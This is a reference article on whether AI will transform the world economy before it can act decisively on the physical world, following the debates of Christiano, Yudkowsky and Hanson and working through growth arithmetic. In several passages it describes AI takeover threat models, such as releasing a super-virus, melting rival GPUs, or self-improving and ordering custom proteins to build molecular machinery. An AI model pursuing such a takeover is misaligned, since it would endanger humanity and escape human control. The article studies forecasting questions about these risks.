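# Economic takeoff and atomic takeoff: will AI transform the economy before it can act decisively on the physical world?

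## What economic takeoff and atomic takeoff mean

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. The term is used mostly by people who study the risks of advanced AI, and much of their debate about it has taken place on the web forum LessWrong. The forum's reference entry, *AI Takeoff*, defines it more narrowly as the process by which an artificial general intelligence goes from some threshold of ability, often "human level", to being superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilisation. Economists used the word first, and Rostow (1960), in *The Stages of Economic Growth*, made "the take-off" the third of five stages from traditional society to the age of high mass-consumption.

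People who expect an AI takeoff disagree about the order of events. Some think AI will visibly speed up the world economy, probably for years, before any AI system is powerful enough to take control from people. Others think an AI could take decisive action in the physical world while the economy still looks ordinary, so almost nobody would expect it.

Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, is the best-known defender of the view that the economy speeds up first. Christiano (2018) argued in the essay *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world.

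Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has debated the subject since at least 2008, thinks AI can act decisively on the physical world before it transforms the economy. On 14 September 2021 he wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay and then debated it with him. The exchange appeared that November as *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*.

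### The 2024 proposal

The terms "economic takeoff" and "atomic takeoff" come from a comment on a LessWrong post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, which the user Raemon published on 28 September 2024 with a poll on replacement terms. Another user, Max H, suggested the pair for the specific dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. (Max H chooses not to give a full name on the forum, and is not the novelist Max Harms.) The comment, which the forum collects in *All of Max H's Comments + Replies*, almost certainly dates from the autumn of 2024, because Max H mentions the poll's current leaders, treats OpenAI's o1, released that September, as the newest model, and expects Anthropic's Opus 3.5 to follow.

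Economic takeoff is rapid, transformative growth of world output, caused by AI, before AI systems could take over. World output, or gross world product, is the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. Atomic takeoff is an AI doing something physically transformative or decisive. "Atomic" refers to matter, not nuclear weapons, and Max H notes in a comment that it does not have to mean nanobots. His examples are releasing a super-virus, hacking or melting all the uncontrolled GPUs (the chips that run most AI), and constructing a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around a star that captures its energy.

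Those examples require vastly different resources. A virus might take one well-equipped laboratory. A Dyson sphere would take an industry many times larger than the present world economy, so production would have to expand enormously first, even if machines carried out the expansion and no national accounts recorded it. The dispute about which takeoff comes first is therefore mostly about acts that need relatively few resources. The act does not have to be hostile. An AI that melted chips on its owners' instructions, to stop anyone else from building a rival, would also have brought about an atomic takeoff.

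As Max H understands them, Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect some kind of atomic takeoff eventually, but one of their main disagreements is about whether economic takeoff will come first. Max H summarizes Christiano's answer as "probably yes" and Yudkowsky's as "maybe".

"Maybe" is milder than what Yudkowsky wrote in 2021. In his discussion with Christiano, he said he expected world output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, and he called it "massively overdetermined" that the world economy would not first double over four years. Still, Max H's wording captures the claim Yudkowsky's argument depends on, which is that AI could act decisively without an economic boom first. Yudkowsky also forecasts that there will be no boom, but the claim could be true even if that forecast is wrong.

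Hardly anyone has adopted the terms "economic takeoff" and "atomic takeoff", which one commenter suggested. Raemon's post did find plenty of readers. It is listed first in *Terminology / Jargon (meta)*, LessWrong's index of posts on vocabulary, with 223 points and 70 comments. But the forum's entry on *AI Takeoff*, last edited three months after the post, still framed the debate as slow against fast and soft against hard. One reader who thanked Raemon for the post hoped for a phrase like "slow doubling before faster doubling" and did not mention economic or atomic takeoff. Anyone who reads further will find the older terms almost everywhere.

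### Why the older words misled people

Much of the confusion came from the word "slow". Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. A world economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be an unprecedented boom. Raemon long assumed that "slow" meant taking more calendar time. Christiano also expected AI to arrive both later and more smoothly than many others did, so "slow" seemed to describe both opinions.

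A "slow" takeoff may even finish earlier than a "fast" one. Raemon argues that in a smooth takeoff, AI systems help produce more and better AI throughout, whereas in a sharp one nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. Christiano made a similar claim in 2018, that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky thought this wording was disingenuous. In the 2021 discussion, he replied that the impact comes "sooner" only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and that people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect large effects later, counting from the present. On his graph, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and reaches its own peak afterwards. Both views are coherent because the shape of a takeoff does not determine when it happens, though the word "slow" can lead people to assume that it does.

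In a model published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He estimates that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. People had been calling this kind of scenario a "slow takeoff", including Scott Alexander, who came to regret using the term. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an article about the model on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but too steep to ski down safely.

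The terms "soft" and "hard" takeoff are older and no clearer. The forum's entry on takeoff distinguishes them by duration. An AI improves itself over years or decades in a soft takeoff, and over minutes, days or months in a hard one. Raemon, however, offered "soft" and "hard" as synonyms for "smooth" and "sharp", which describe the shape of the takeoff.

Raemon preferred "smooth" and "sharp", and Max H reports that these were leading the poll, along with "gradual" and "abrupt". Max H objected that people had come to associate such words with the recent record of AI progress. Researchers have found scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, and chatbots have improved in fairly even steps. Many people take this as a sign that takeoff will go as Christiano describes. Max H thinks that, if anything, it suggests the opposite. Nobody can tell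 from steady gains on a benchmark (a standard test of AI ability) at which point on the graph something economically or technologically transformative happens. And if laboratories can improve models faster than businesses can put them to use, each model becomes obsolete before it has changed much. Max H's example was o1, which was already at "PhD level" in many fields but did not look likely to replace much human labour before its successor came out.

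This is a good objection to the inference, but it does not establish the opposite conclusion. Businesses that skip one model may adopt the next, and the lag for AI in general could be much shorter than comparing one model with its replacement suggests.

### When it starts, how smooth it is, and what comes first

These arguments merge three questions: when takeoff starts (known in the field as "timelines"), how smoothly AI capabilities grow, and whether the economic boom or the decisive physical act comes first. Max H's question is about the order, and answering the other two doesn't answer it.

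A takeoff can be smooth and decades away yet still be very short, as a comment under Raemon's post illustrates with numbers. Suppose that superintelligence needs 10³⁴ arithmetic operations and that the earliest transformative AI needs 3 × 10³³. Capability might rise smoothly with computing power, and both systems might be decades away because so much computing is expensive. But superintelligence would need only a little over three times as much computing as the earliest transformative AI, and developers could cross that gap in a year. An economy that had only a year to respond might show very little change before superintelligence arrived.

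Another comment in the thread argues for measuring takeoff by what AI can do rather than by economic output. The reason is that the commenter does not expect world growth of, say, 25% a year before AI is far beyond human ability, provided that AI arrives soon, AI systems improve AI software without needing new hardware, and nobody deliberately slows down. The commenter has low confidence in this forecast, but it describes a consistent world in which AI passes through every intermediate level of capability and the economic boom still comes late.

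The questions are still related. The same commenter lists six properties of takeoff that people conflate, including how predictable progress is and whether software improvements alone can sustain it, and calls them "quite correlated". If AI can improve further only with new chip factories and power stations, building them takes time and shows up in economic output. So evidence about how smooth progress is, or about the role of hardware, can shift one's estimate of which takeoff comes first, provided an argument connects the two.

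Economic takeoff and atomic takeoff may not both happen. Christiano's "fast" strictly means "not slow", but Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, pointed out that this leaves a further possibility, "no takeoff", in which AI arrives but world growth never accelerates to a very high level, perhaps 30% in a year. Similarly, an atomic takeoff that ended human civilisation could rule out an economic one altogether, and a world that kept its AI systems under control might have an economic takeoff without an atomic one for a very long time.

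One commenter found all the pairs too crude, because "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. The commenter prefers to name a starting point and an end point and give the number of years between them. This also works for the order of the two takeoffs.

### A simple test of the order

The following arithmetic is this reference's own illustration; neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky proposed it. Start the clock on the day when an AI first exists that could drive a growth boom if the economy made full use of it. Three quantities then decide the order:

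- g is the number of years from that day until an AI exists that is able to act decisively.
- p is the preparation time, which that second AI needs to gather means and carry out the act.
- d is the diffusion lag, the time between AI being able to do a kind of work and the economy using it widely for that work.

Growth accelerates in year d, and the decisive act takes place in year g + p. Growth therefore accelerates first if g + p is greater than d. A four-year doubling of world output finishes in year d + 4, so it comes before the decisive act only if g + p is greater than d + 4.

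| g | p | d | Growth accelerates | Four-year doubling would finish | Decisive act | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | year 5 | year 9 | year 3 | The act comes two years before any boom |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | year 3 | year 7 | year 8 | The boom comes first and the doubling finishes a year before the act |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | year 2 | year 6 | year 4 | The boom starts first and the act interrupts it |
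| −1 | ½ | 2 | year 2 | year 6 | half a year before the clock starts | The act comes before any AI could drive a boom |

In the first row, the two kinds of AI arrive only two years apart and businesses are slow to adopt, which produces Yudkowsky's order even though capabilities may have grown quite smoothly throughout. The second row has Christiano's order. The third fits neither man's view well, because people would see growth take off and have two years to react, but the four-year doubling would never be completed.

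In the fourth row, g is negative because AI able to act decisively comes before AI able to drive a boom. This could happen because a boom needs AI that can do a wide range of work, much of it physical, reliably and cheaply enough for millions of firms, while a decisive act might need extreme skill in only one or two fields. If the two abilities arrive together, g is zero, and which takeoff comes first depends only on whether preparation takes longer than diffusion.

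By the strict definition of economic takeoff, the growth has to come before AI systems *could* take over, whether or not any of them has begun to prepare. So p doesn't matter, only whether g comes before d. The second row still passes, because growth accelerates in year 3 and the dangerous AI arrives in year 6, but the doubling now finishes a year too late.

The three quantities also affect one another. Very capable AI could take over the work of installing AI in firms, which would shorten d. A boom that filled the world with robots and automated laboratories would shorten p, because most of what an AI would need in order to act would already be built.

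## Christiano's model: the economy speeds up first

Christiano expects AI that could drive a growth boom to arrive years before AI that could act decisively, and he expects the economy to use the earlier AI in the meantime. In the notation above, g is comfortably larger than d. He made the case in *Takeoff speeds* and defended it in his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky.

### The doubling criterion

Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. He expects this to happen, and he also expects an eight-year doubling to finish before the first two-year doubling begins.

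Output that doubles in n years grows on average by 2 to the power 1/n, minus 1, each year:

| Time to double | Average yearly growth |
| --- | --- |
| 23 years | 3% (roughly the present rate) |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

In 2021 Christiano put current world growth at 3–4% a year. At 3%, the world economy grows 13% in four years. He predicts a four-year period in which it doubles, which would take average growth of about 19% a year. An economy that grew by 5%, 12%, 22% and 40% in successive years would also double, so the period could begin at a rate the world has seen before and end in a clear boom.

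The test also needs a rule about whose output counts. Otherwise, if an AI suddenly killed everyone and then built on an enormous scale, measured output would stop and the catastrophe would never count as a fast takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 article on Astral Codex Ten, suggests counting whatever the AIs produce, even with no people left. Yudkowsky accepted a similar reading for the sake of argument, in which an AI that consumed the solar system within days would have caused the first one-year doubling.

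Christiano focuses on output because faster growth is one of the simplest effects of very powerful AI to define, and because he thinks it is a good indicator of the others, including large military advantages. This is plausible up to a point, since an AI that could give one country an overwhelming military lead would have to be very good at research, engineering and planning, and businesses pay for all of those. But world output adds up everything the economy does, so it mostly reflects AI that is useful across many kinds of work, and an AI with one extraordinary and dangerous skill could leave it almost unchanged.

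If the barometer works, people can use it to predict what the world will be like when the most powerful AI arrives. Christiano expects that strange things will already be happening by then and that most people will be alarmed. He also expects power to be more evenly spread than it would be after a sudden breakthrough. In 2018 he wrote that an AI somewhat cruder than the first really powerful one would almost certainly give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to prevail over everyone else, if it appeared that year. He doesn't expect it to give that advantage when it is actually built, because he thinks rivals will have systems nearly as good by then.

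### The basic argument

Christiano's central argument has two stated premises and needs a third:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.
3. Enough time passes between the two for the effects of the first to show up in world output.

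If all three are true, growth accelerates before the incredibly intelligent AI exists. Christiano gives the example of an AI that can make world output grow by 50% a year but not by 100%. He guesses that it would arrive years, rather than months or decades, before an AI that can reach 100%. Output growing at 50% a year doubles in about 21 months, which is already much faster than doubling in four years. To get to the four-year doubling, one has to apply the argument again to an earlier, still weaker AI.

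Hardly anyone denies the first premise. Yudkowsky grants that one can nearly always find an earlier system that was almost as good in some respect, but he disputes the second premise.

Christiano believes the second premise mainly because developers will be trying to make AI useful. He argues that technologies improve fairly steadily in the respects people are working on, and that abrupt changes come mainly in respects nobody was trying to improve. (He explains the leap from chimpanzees to humans the same way, since evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science.) If a simple change would make an AI ten times as useful, a company that sells AI has a strong incentive to find it early, while its systems are still weak.

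Christiano then answers the arguments for fast takeoff one at a time, in similar ways. He responds to the argument that AI will improve itself by saying that AI mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI great at it. He responds to the argument that powerful AI will spread through the economy at once by saying that AI of intermediate power will take an intermediate time to spread. He concludes that these arguments are all consistent with continuous, accelerating growth and don't undermine it even when taken together.

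That conclusion is too strong. An argument can be consistent with smooth growth and still be evidence for abrupt change, and several such arguments together would be stronger evidence. Christiano has shown that none of them rules out his view, but not how probable his view is.

The essay discusses the third premise least, but this premise matters a great deal for the order. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, distinguishes "capabilities takeoff", how quickly AI's abilities improve around human level, from "impact takeoff", how quickly its effect on some part of the world grows. Deployment decisions affect impact takeoff much more than capabilities takeoff. Christiano's reasoning about developers and usefulness mostly concerns capabilities, but his criterion measures impact.

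### Why somebody would have built the weaker system

Christiano argues that investors would fund a weaker AI before a laboratory could go straight from an unremarkable system to one able to take over the world by training a single enormous model. If a project can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier to train one that could merely transform the world. The owner of that weaker AI would have had six months of what Christiano calls "absurd profits".

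Christiano makes a similar argument about military power. If the finished system would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have spent less money earlier on a system that gave a fairly large military advantage, then used it to take the leader's assets.

Both arguments assume that half the spending buys a system with a large part of the ability, that investors can see this in advance, and that the owner can control the system and put it to work within months. If any of these assumptions is false, people may have had no reason to build the intermediate system.

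Even if they are all true, the argument covers only six months of profits, and the doubling takes four years. Covering that period means repeating the argument backwards in eight six-month steps. If the cost halves at each step, as in Christiano's example, the first system in the chain costs 1/256 as much as the last, or about $4 billion if the last costs $1 trillion. AI that cheap, or other AI available at the same time, would have to be useful enough to start the doubling. Christiano doesn't say that the cost would keep halving at this rate, and it could fall more slowly. Still, the profit motive is better evidence that the weaker system comes first than that it comes four years earlier.

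Christiano expects so much money to flow into AI that few opportunities of this kind will be missed. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he put annual research and development spending at around $10 billion for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware, and bet on something more like trillions before the end. He expected most of that money to come from investors hoping for future profit, though he thought AI revenues would probably be in the trillions too. He estimated that Google then made up about 1% of the US economy, and that Google and its peers would make up 10–20% in this scenario.

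In such a boom, Christiano said, companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Chip manufacturing would expand enormously and push up the prices of its inputs. Steel production might stay flat or even fall as manufacturers turned to making computers. Yudkowsky asked where a general AI boom could happen when regulation already holds back housing, medicine and aircraft, and Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He said some governments might refuse to allow the construction, but it was unlikely that all of them would.

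Heavy investment also makes sudden advances less likely, because it is easier to make a big improvement to something neglected than to something that thousands of well-paid people are already improving. Christiano attributes sudden advances such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, partly to this kind of neglect. Individual programmers had set the standard in computer Go before DeepMind, a large laboratory, took it on. Even so, he thinks the jump was worth only a few years of ordinary progress. After an industry has invested trillions, he doesn't expect anyone to find a cheap route to far better AI that the rest have overlooked.

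He made the same point about returns on research. It surprises him when research produces something worth much more than it cost, though a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case chosen because it worked well. If a system could improve itself to world-ending ability in a day, he would expect that another system, years earlier, could have done it in a month, so the earlier system would have been the one to do it.

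Yudkowsky pointed out that Christiano's claim rules out somebody spending $1 billion on the approach that leads to dangerous AI before anybody else has spent $100 million on it. Heavy spending on AI in general would not prevent that if most of the money went to other approaches. His claim therefore requires the dangerous system to be a fairly typical example of the technology that is already earning trillions. When Yudkowsky asked whether this was his prediction, Christiano agreed, for some suitably precise version of "typical".

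### How AI would overtake human researchers

The most dramatic versions of fast takeoff depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. Christiano also expects this to happen, but he disagrees about how fast it will be when it begins to matter.

At first, people do almost all AI research and AI systems help a little. The systems improve, so their contribution grows faster than the human one, and eventually the two are about equal. Christiano calls this the crossover point. Here is an invented example, in which people contribute a constant 1 unit of research a year and the contribution of AI doubles every year:

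| Year | People | AI | Total | Growth in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.125 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 11% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 67% |

The total speeds up noticeably around year 3, when the two contributions are equal, even though nothing about the AI changes suddenly. It speeds up because its faster-growing part is no longer small. Christiano said in 2021 that he expected "a somewhat rapid change" of this sort at the crossover point.

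The pace after that depends on how long AI takes to double its usefulness when it first matches the human contribution. If AI's usefulness has been doubling about once a year, an AI that has just reached that point is also working at roughly that pace, so Christiano estimates that the next doubling will take about a year, not weeks. If AI overtook people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, it must have made no important contribution at any of the speeds in between. He compared this with predicting that human culture would be infinitely fast when it overtook biological evolution. The more obvious prediction, he said, is that culture overtakes evolution when it becomes as fast as evolution.

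Progress would then accelerate. Christiano suggested that once AI had doubled the whole field's productivity, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. He meant the field's actual output, including all the delays that people and institutions cause. He said his prediction would have been wrong if some human gatekeeper held up the process so badly that overall research never became twice as fast.

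The forecast assumes that the speed of research can be measured, which Yudkowsky doubted. Christiano proposed measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, or how quickly the quality or revenue of AI's output rises when spending stays the same. For a game like Go, one can use the yearly gain in Elo, a player rating. Yudkowsky thought the computing-power measure would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important.

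The crossover account is also in tension with the doubling criterion. If successive doublings take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, they add up to only 24 months. AI could therefore go from matching human researchers to vastly exceeding them in about two years, which is too short for a complete four-year doubling of world output. For Christiano's order to hold, either economic growth must already have accelerated before the crossover, while people were still doing most AI research, or the time it takes to build factories and power stations must keep output from doubling in a single year until well after the crossover. The crossover account alone gives no reason to believe either, though his expectation of trillions in investment and revenue fits the first possibility.

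### The growth arithmetic

Christiano sees AI that improves AI as one more step in an acceleration that began long before computers. His blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0, using estimates compiled by the economist Brad DeLong. The first doubling took 1,000 years. The next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. Since then, doublings have slowed to 20 years or more.

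Davidson's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* sets out an explanation from growth theory for both the acceleration and the slowdown. For most of history, extra output supported more people and paid for more capital and better technology. All three raised output further, so growth sped up. In the late 19th century, families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, so higher output stopped producing more workers. AI that could do people's work might restore the link between output and labor, because extra output can buy more computers.

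The following derivation is this reference's own. Suppose that world output Y grows according to

dY/dt = aY¹⁺ᵇ

where a and b are constants. The growth rate, as a proportion of output, is then aYᵇ. If b is zero, the rate never changes and every doubling takes equally long. If b is greater than zero, a bigger economy grows faster, and b measures the strength of that feedback.

Solving the equation for positive b shows that output takes (1 − 2⁻ᵇ) / (abYᵇ) years to double from any starting level Y. Each doubling therefore takes 2⁻ᵇ times as long as the one before. If b = 1 and the first doubling takes 8 years, the next ones take 4, 2, 1 and so on. These times add up to 16 years, at which point the formula gives infinite output. Real growth would hit some limit before then, so only the earlier part of the curve is useful.

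A doubling that takes T years begins T / (1 − 2⁻ᵇ) years before that final date and ends T × 2⁻ᵇ / (1 − 2⁻ᵇ) years before it. The four-year doubling therefore ends 4 × 2⁻ᵇ / (1 − 2⁻ᵇ) years before the final date, and the one-year doubling begins 1 / (1 − 2⁻ᵇ) years before it. The four-year doubling ends by the time the one-year doubling begins only if 4 × 2⁻ᵇ is at least 1, so b must be at most 2.

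| b | Each doubling takes | When the four-year doubling ends | Christiano's criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ½ | 0.71 times as long | 6.2 years before the one-year doubling begins | Slow |
| 1 | half as long | 2 years before | Slow |
| 2 | a quarter as long | just as it begins | Borderline |
| 3 | an eighth as long | 7 months after it has begun | Fast |

In the last row, growth follows one smooth formula throughout, with no breakthrough and no missing intermediate stage, yet takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition. Smooth growth therefore does not guarantee his order unless the feedback is also weak enough. The same limit on b applies to his prediction about eight-year and two-year doublings, because those doubling times also differ by a factor of four.

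The historical record supports Christiano here. Between the 1,000-year doubling and the 15-year one, each doubling took on average about 0.55 times as long as the last, which corresponds to a b of about 0.9. The sharpest drop on his list was to a third, from 600 years to 200. The research group AI Impacts looked further back for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The cases it points to are prehistoric and include the period between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, for which any estimate of world output is very rough.

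In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano projects that the economy will double in 20 years, then in 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 years, which is close to the pattern for b = 1. He said he had little idea whether this sequence would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. A reader objected that the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% to 3.5%, which seemed unprecedented. The reader added that the fastest growth might already be over. Christiano prefers to extrapolate from the longer record. He calls both extrapolations speculative, but thinks it is more speculative to extend the last 40 years indefinitely.

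The long record only describes economies in which people did the thinking and new workers took about 20 years to grow up, and this limitation matters more for the order of the takeoffs. A company can copy an AI system in minutes and use the copies to design its successor. We can't tell from past growth rates whether that would make b much larger than it has ever been, or whether the slow work of building physical things would hold b down.

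### How sure Christiano is

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano, the leading defender of gradual takeoff, still gave fast takeoff a probability of about one third. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, were about as confident in gradual takeoff as he was. They gave his doubling criterion a 69% chance of being met, about four points lower than before his debate with Yudkowsky.

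Christiano was more confident of a weaker prediction. In 2021 he said it was very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any AI catastrophe, though this might come too late to be a helpful warning. A year of 10% growth would be extraordinary, but it is about half the average annual rate needed for output to double in four years.

He also named circumstances in which he would trust his model less, and each of them undermines a particular step in his reasoning.

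Christiano said his prediction might not hold if advanced AI arrived very early. Yudkowsky had asked whether the prediction would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano replied that if this meant a Dyson sphere, and not just things feeling crazy, important assumptions behind his prediction would have failed and he wouldn't put much stock in it. That date has passed, but his reasoning still applies, because an early arrival leaves less time for investment to build up and for businesses to adopt weaker systems. In Davidson's model, early arrival also makes a fast takeoff more likely. His central estimate was that training human-level AI would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms. If that estimate were 10³¹, which would imply an earlier arrival, he would give a 40% chance to a takeoff lasting less than a year and a 70% chance to one lasting less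 than three.

A sudden jump in spending would also weaken the prediction. Christiano said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if cumulative research spending on AI had been $100 billion and people then spent $1 trillion in a single year. The investment argument depends on someone having tried the smaller sum first and had time to profit from it. A tenfold jump could take developers past the merely transformative system before anyone had sold its services.

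Christiano thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. AI systems would meanwhile have kept improving, and might be far better than human researchers when they were first allowed to take part. The crossover would then happen at a much higher speed than one doubling a year. A long ban on automated AI research, if lifted all at once, could therefore produce the abrupt takeoff its supporters wanted to prevent.

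In 2023 Christiano restated slow takeoff as general AI systems earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. He also said he had raised his probability that scaling up deep learning, the method behind current AI, would lead to transformation soon from 25% to 50%. His model predicts the rapid growth in revenue and investment that impressed him. But if transformation does come soon, the economy will have fewer years to speed up first.

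## Yudkowsky's model: a decisive act can come first

Yudkowsky expects AI that could act decisively to arrive soon after AI that could drive a growth boom, or possibly before it. He also expects the economy to be slow to use either kind. In the notation above, g is small or negative and d is large. He made this case in his 2021 commentary on *Takeoff speeds*, but parts of it go back to 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson.

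### The debate with Hanson

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in many blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the posts in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, in which many people invented many things over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought it would take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

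Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools all help improve one another. UberTool sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Until then, it would hardly show up in world output. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

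Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had his team build tools that would help them build better tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without displacing anybody. Hanson argued that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so a small group with a few big ideas rarely gets far ahead.

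Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's list of factors that let one competitor pull away from the others, but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A better computer mouse might make an engineer slightly quicker, but it can't give the engineer a better brain, whereas an AI could work directly on its own software. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea, and he saw no reason AIs should build on their successes better than teams of people with tools.

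### How much improvement does improvement buy?

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned recursivity into a question about returns on investment. Suppose that an AI uses its intelligence to get more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, and so becomes more intelligent. How much further improvement can it then make? He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment, and describes three cases using a number k, borrowed from reactor physics, for how much new improvement each unit of improvement leads to. The last column of this table is not in his paper:

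| k | Yudkowsky's name | What happens | Which takeoff comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 | Fizzle | Each gain leads to a smaller one, and progress peters out | Neither |
| Slightly above 1 | Combustion | AIs do a growing share of the world's thinking, and growth rises gradually | Economic |
| Well above 1, with quick returns | Explosion | One AI improves itself far beyond people before anyone builds new factories for it | Atomic |

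In the fizzle case, an AI's gains might grow only with the logarithm of the work it invests. An AI that invested 1,000 units of work would gain about 6.908 units. If it added that gain to its original 1,000 units and tried again, it would gain 6.915 units, and further rounds would change almost nothing.

Yudkowsky describes the combustion case as roughly Hanson's view. Hanson predicted very fast growth, with the world economy doubling every one to twelve months. But the speed-up happens across the whole economy, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of it.

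The explosion case depends on quick returns as well as large ones. If an AI had to wait for a new chip factory after each improvement, the economy would have time to respond. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals access to far more computers, all of which already exist. By the time it runs out of easy improvements, it can predict how proteins fold. It then orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories, some of which delivered within 72 hours, and uses them to start building molecular machinery. Both g and p are very short, and the economy doesn't have to grow at all.

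Yudkowsky had placed the ability to predict protein structures late in an intelligence explosion, but AI has since gained it without one. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 became good enough at the task to start replacing other methods, as he noted in 2021, and it did so without improving itself or having much effect on the world.

Yudkowsky also asked readers to imagine minds that run a million times as fast as ours, and so live through the time between Socrates and Alan Turing in 21 hours. He doubted that they would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of computer chips. If only thinking time mattered, they would need 47 seconds. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander points out that other inputs would limit progress long before it became that fast. Chip designers also need experiments, materials and machines, and faster thinking would not speed those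 up a million times.

Yudkowsky treats the size of the returns as an open problem in the paper. He gives reasons for thinking they are large, but he has no measurement of k. So he explains what would have to be true for one AI to outpace the economy, but says much less about how likely that is.

### From technology to impact

Christiano's essay describes fast takeoff as growth that accelerates from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky replied in their published exchange that he doesn't expect growth ever to reach 3,000%. He expects it to stay at 5% a year, his rough figure for the present rate, until everyone dies within seconds and the AI turns the world into something else.

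He thinks growth will stay on trend because world output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance. It is the sum of what millions of businesses produce, so a breakthrough in one industry changes the total little while the others carry on as before. An AI that built its own physical technology would not depend on those businesses, so what usually keeps growth steady would not hold it back.

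Yudkowsky's main objection is to Christiano's claim that an AI slightly worse than a high-impact one would have almost as great an impact. He separates three things that this claim treats as one: technology (the ideas, code and hardware that go into a system), cognition (what the system can do) and impact (what it changes in the world). Technology can improve in small steps while cognition jumps, and cognition can improve in small steps while impact jumps.

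AlphaGo is Yudkowsky's example of a jump in cognition. It added only a few new ideas to existing AI technology, yet broke the trend in how well computers played Go. He uses vaccines to illustrate the link between cognition and impact. An AI that can design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is much more capable, but it changes very little if approval still takes years. A still better AI might find a way around the approval process, and the impact would suddenly be enormous.

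Christiano answered part of this in their discussion. He said he had no strong view about whether an earlier system would contain 90% of the technology, but he claimed that earlier systems could do practically the same thing as the one that ends the world. His view is therefore consistent with AlphaGo having few new ideas, though it might not be consistent with AlphaGo's jump in playing strength. The vaccine example is a more serious problem for him, because it shows how a long series of steadily better systems could leave world output unchanged.

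### Why the gap might be short

Yudkowsky thinks there is a core of general problem-solving ability, partly because a fairly small change to ape brains produced people who could do many new things. An AI that acquired this core would become good at many kinds of work at once, including science, strategy and AI research. If that is right, the same system might be able both to do most of the economy's work and to act decisively, and g would be close to zero.

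MIRI's statement *The Problem* somewhat supports a negative g. It predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and that strong AIs will fall well outside the human range.

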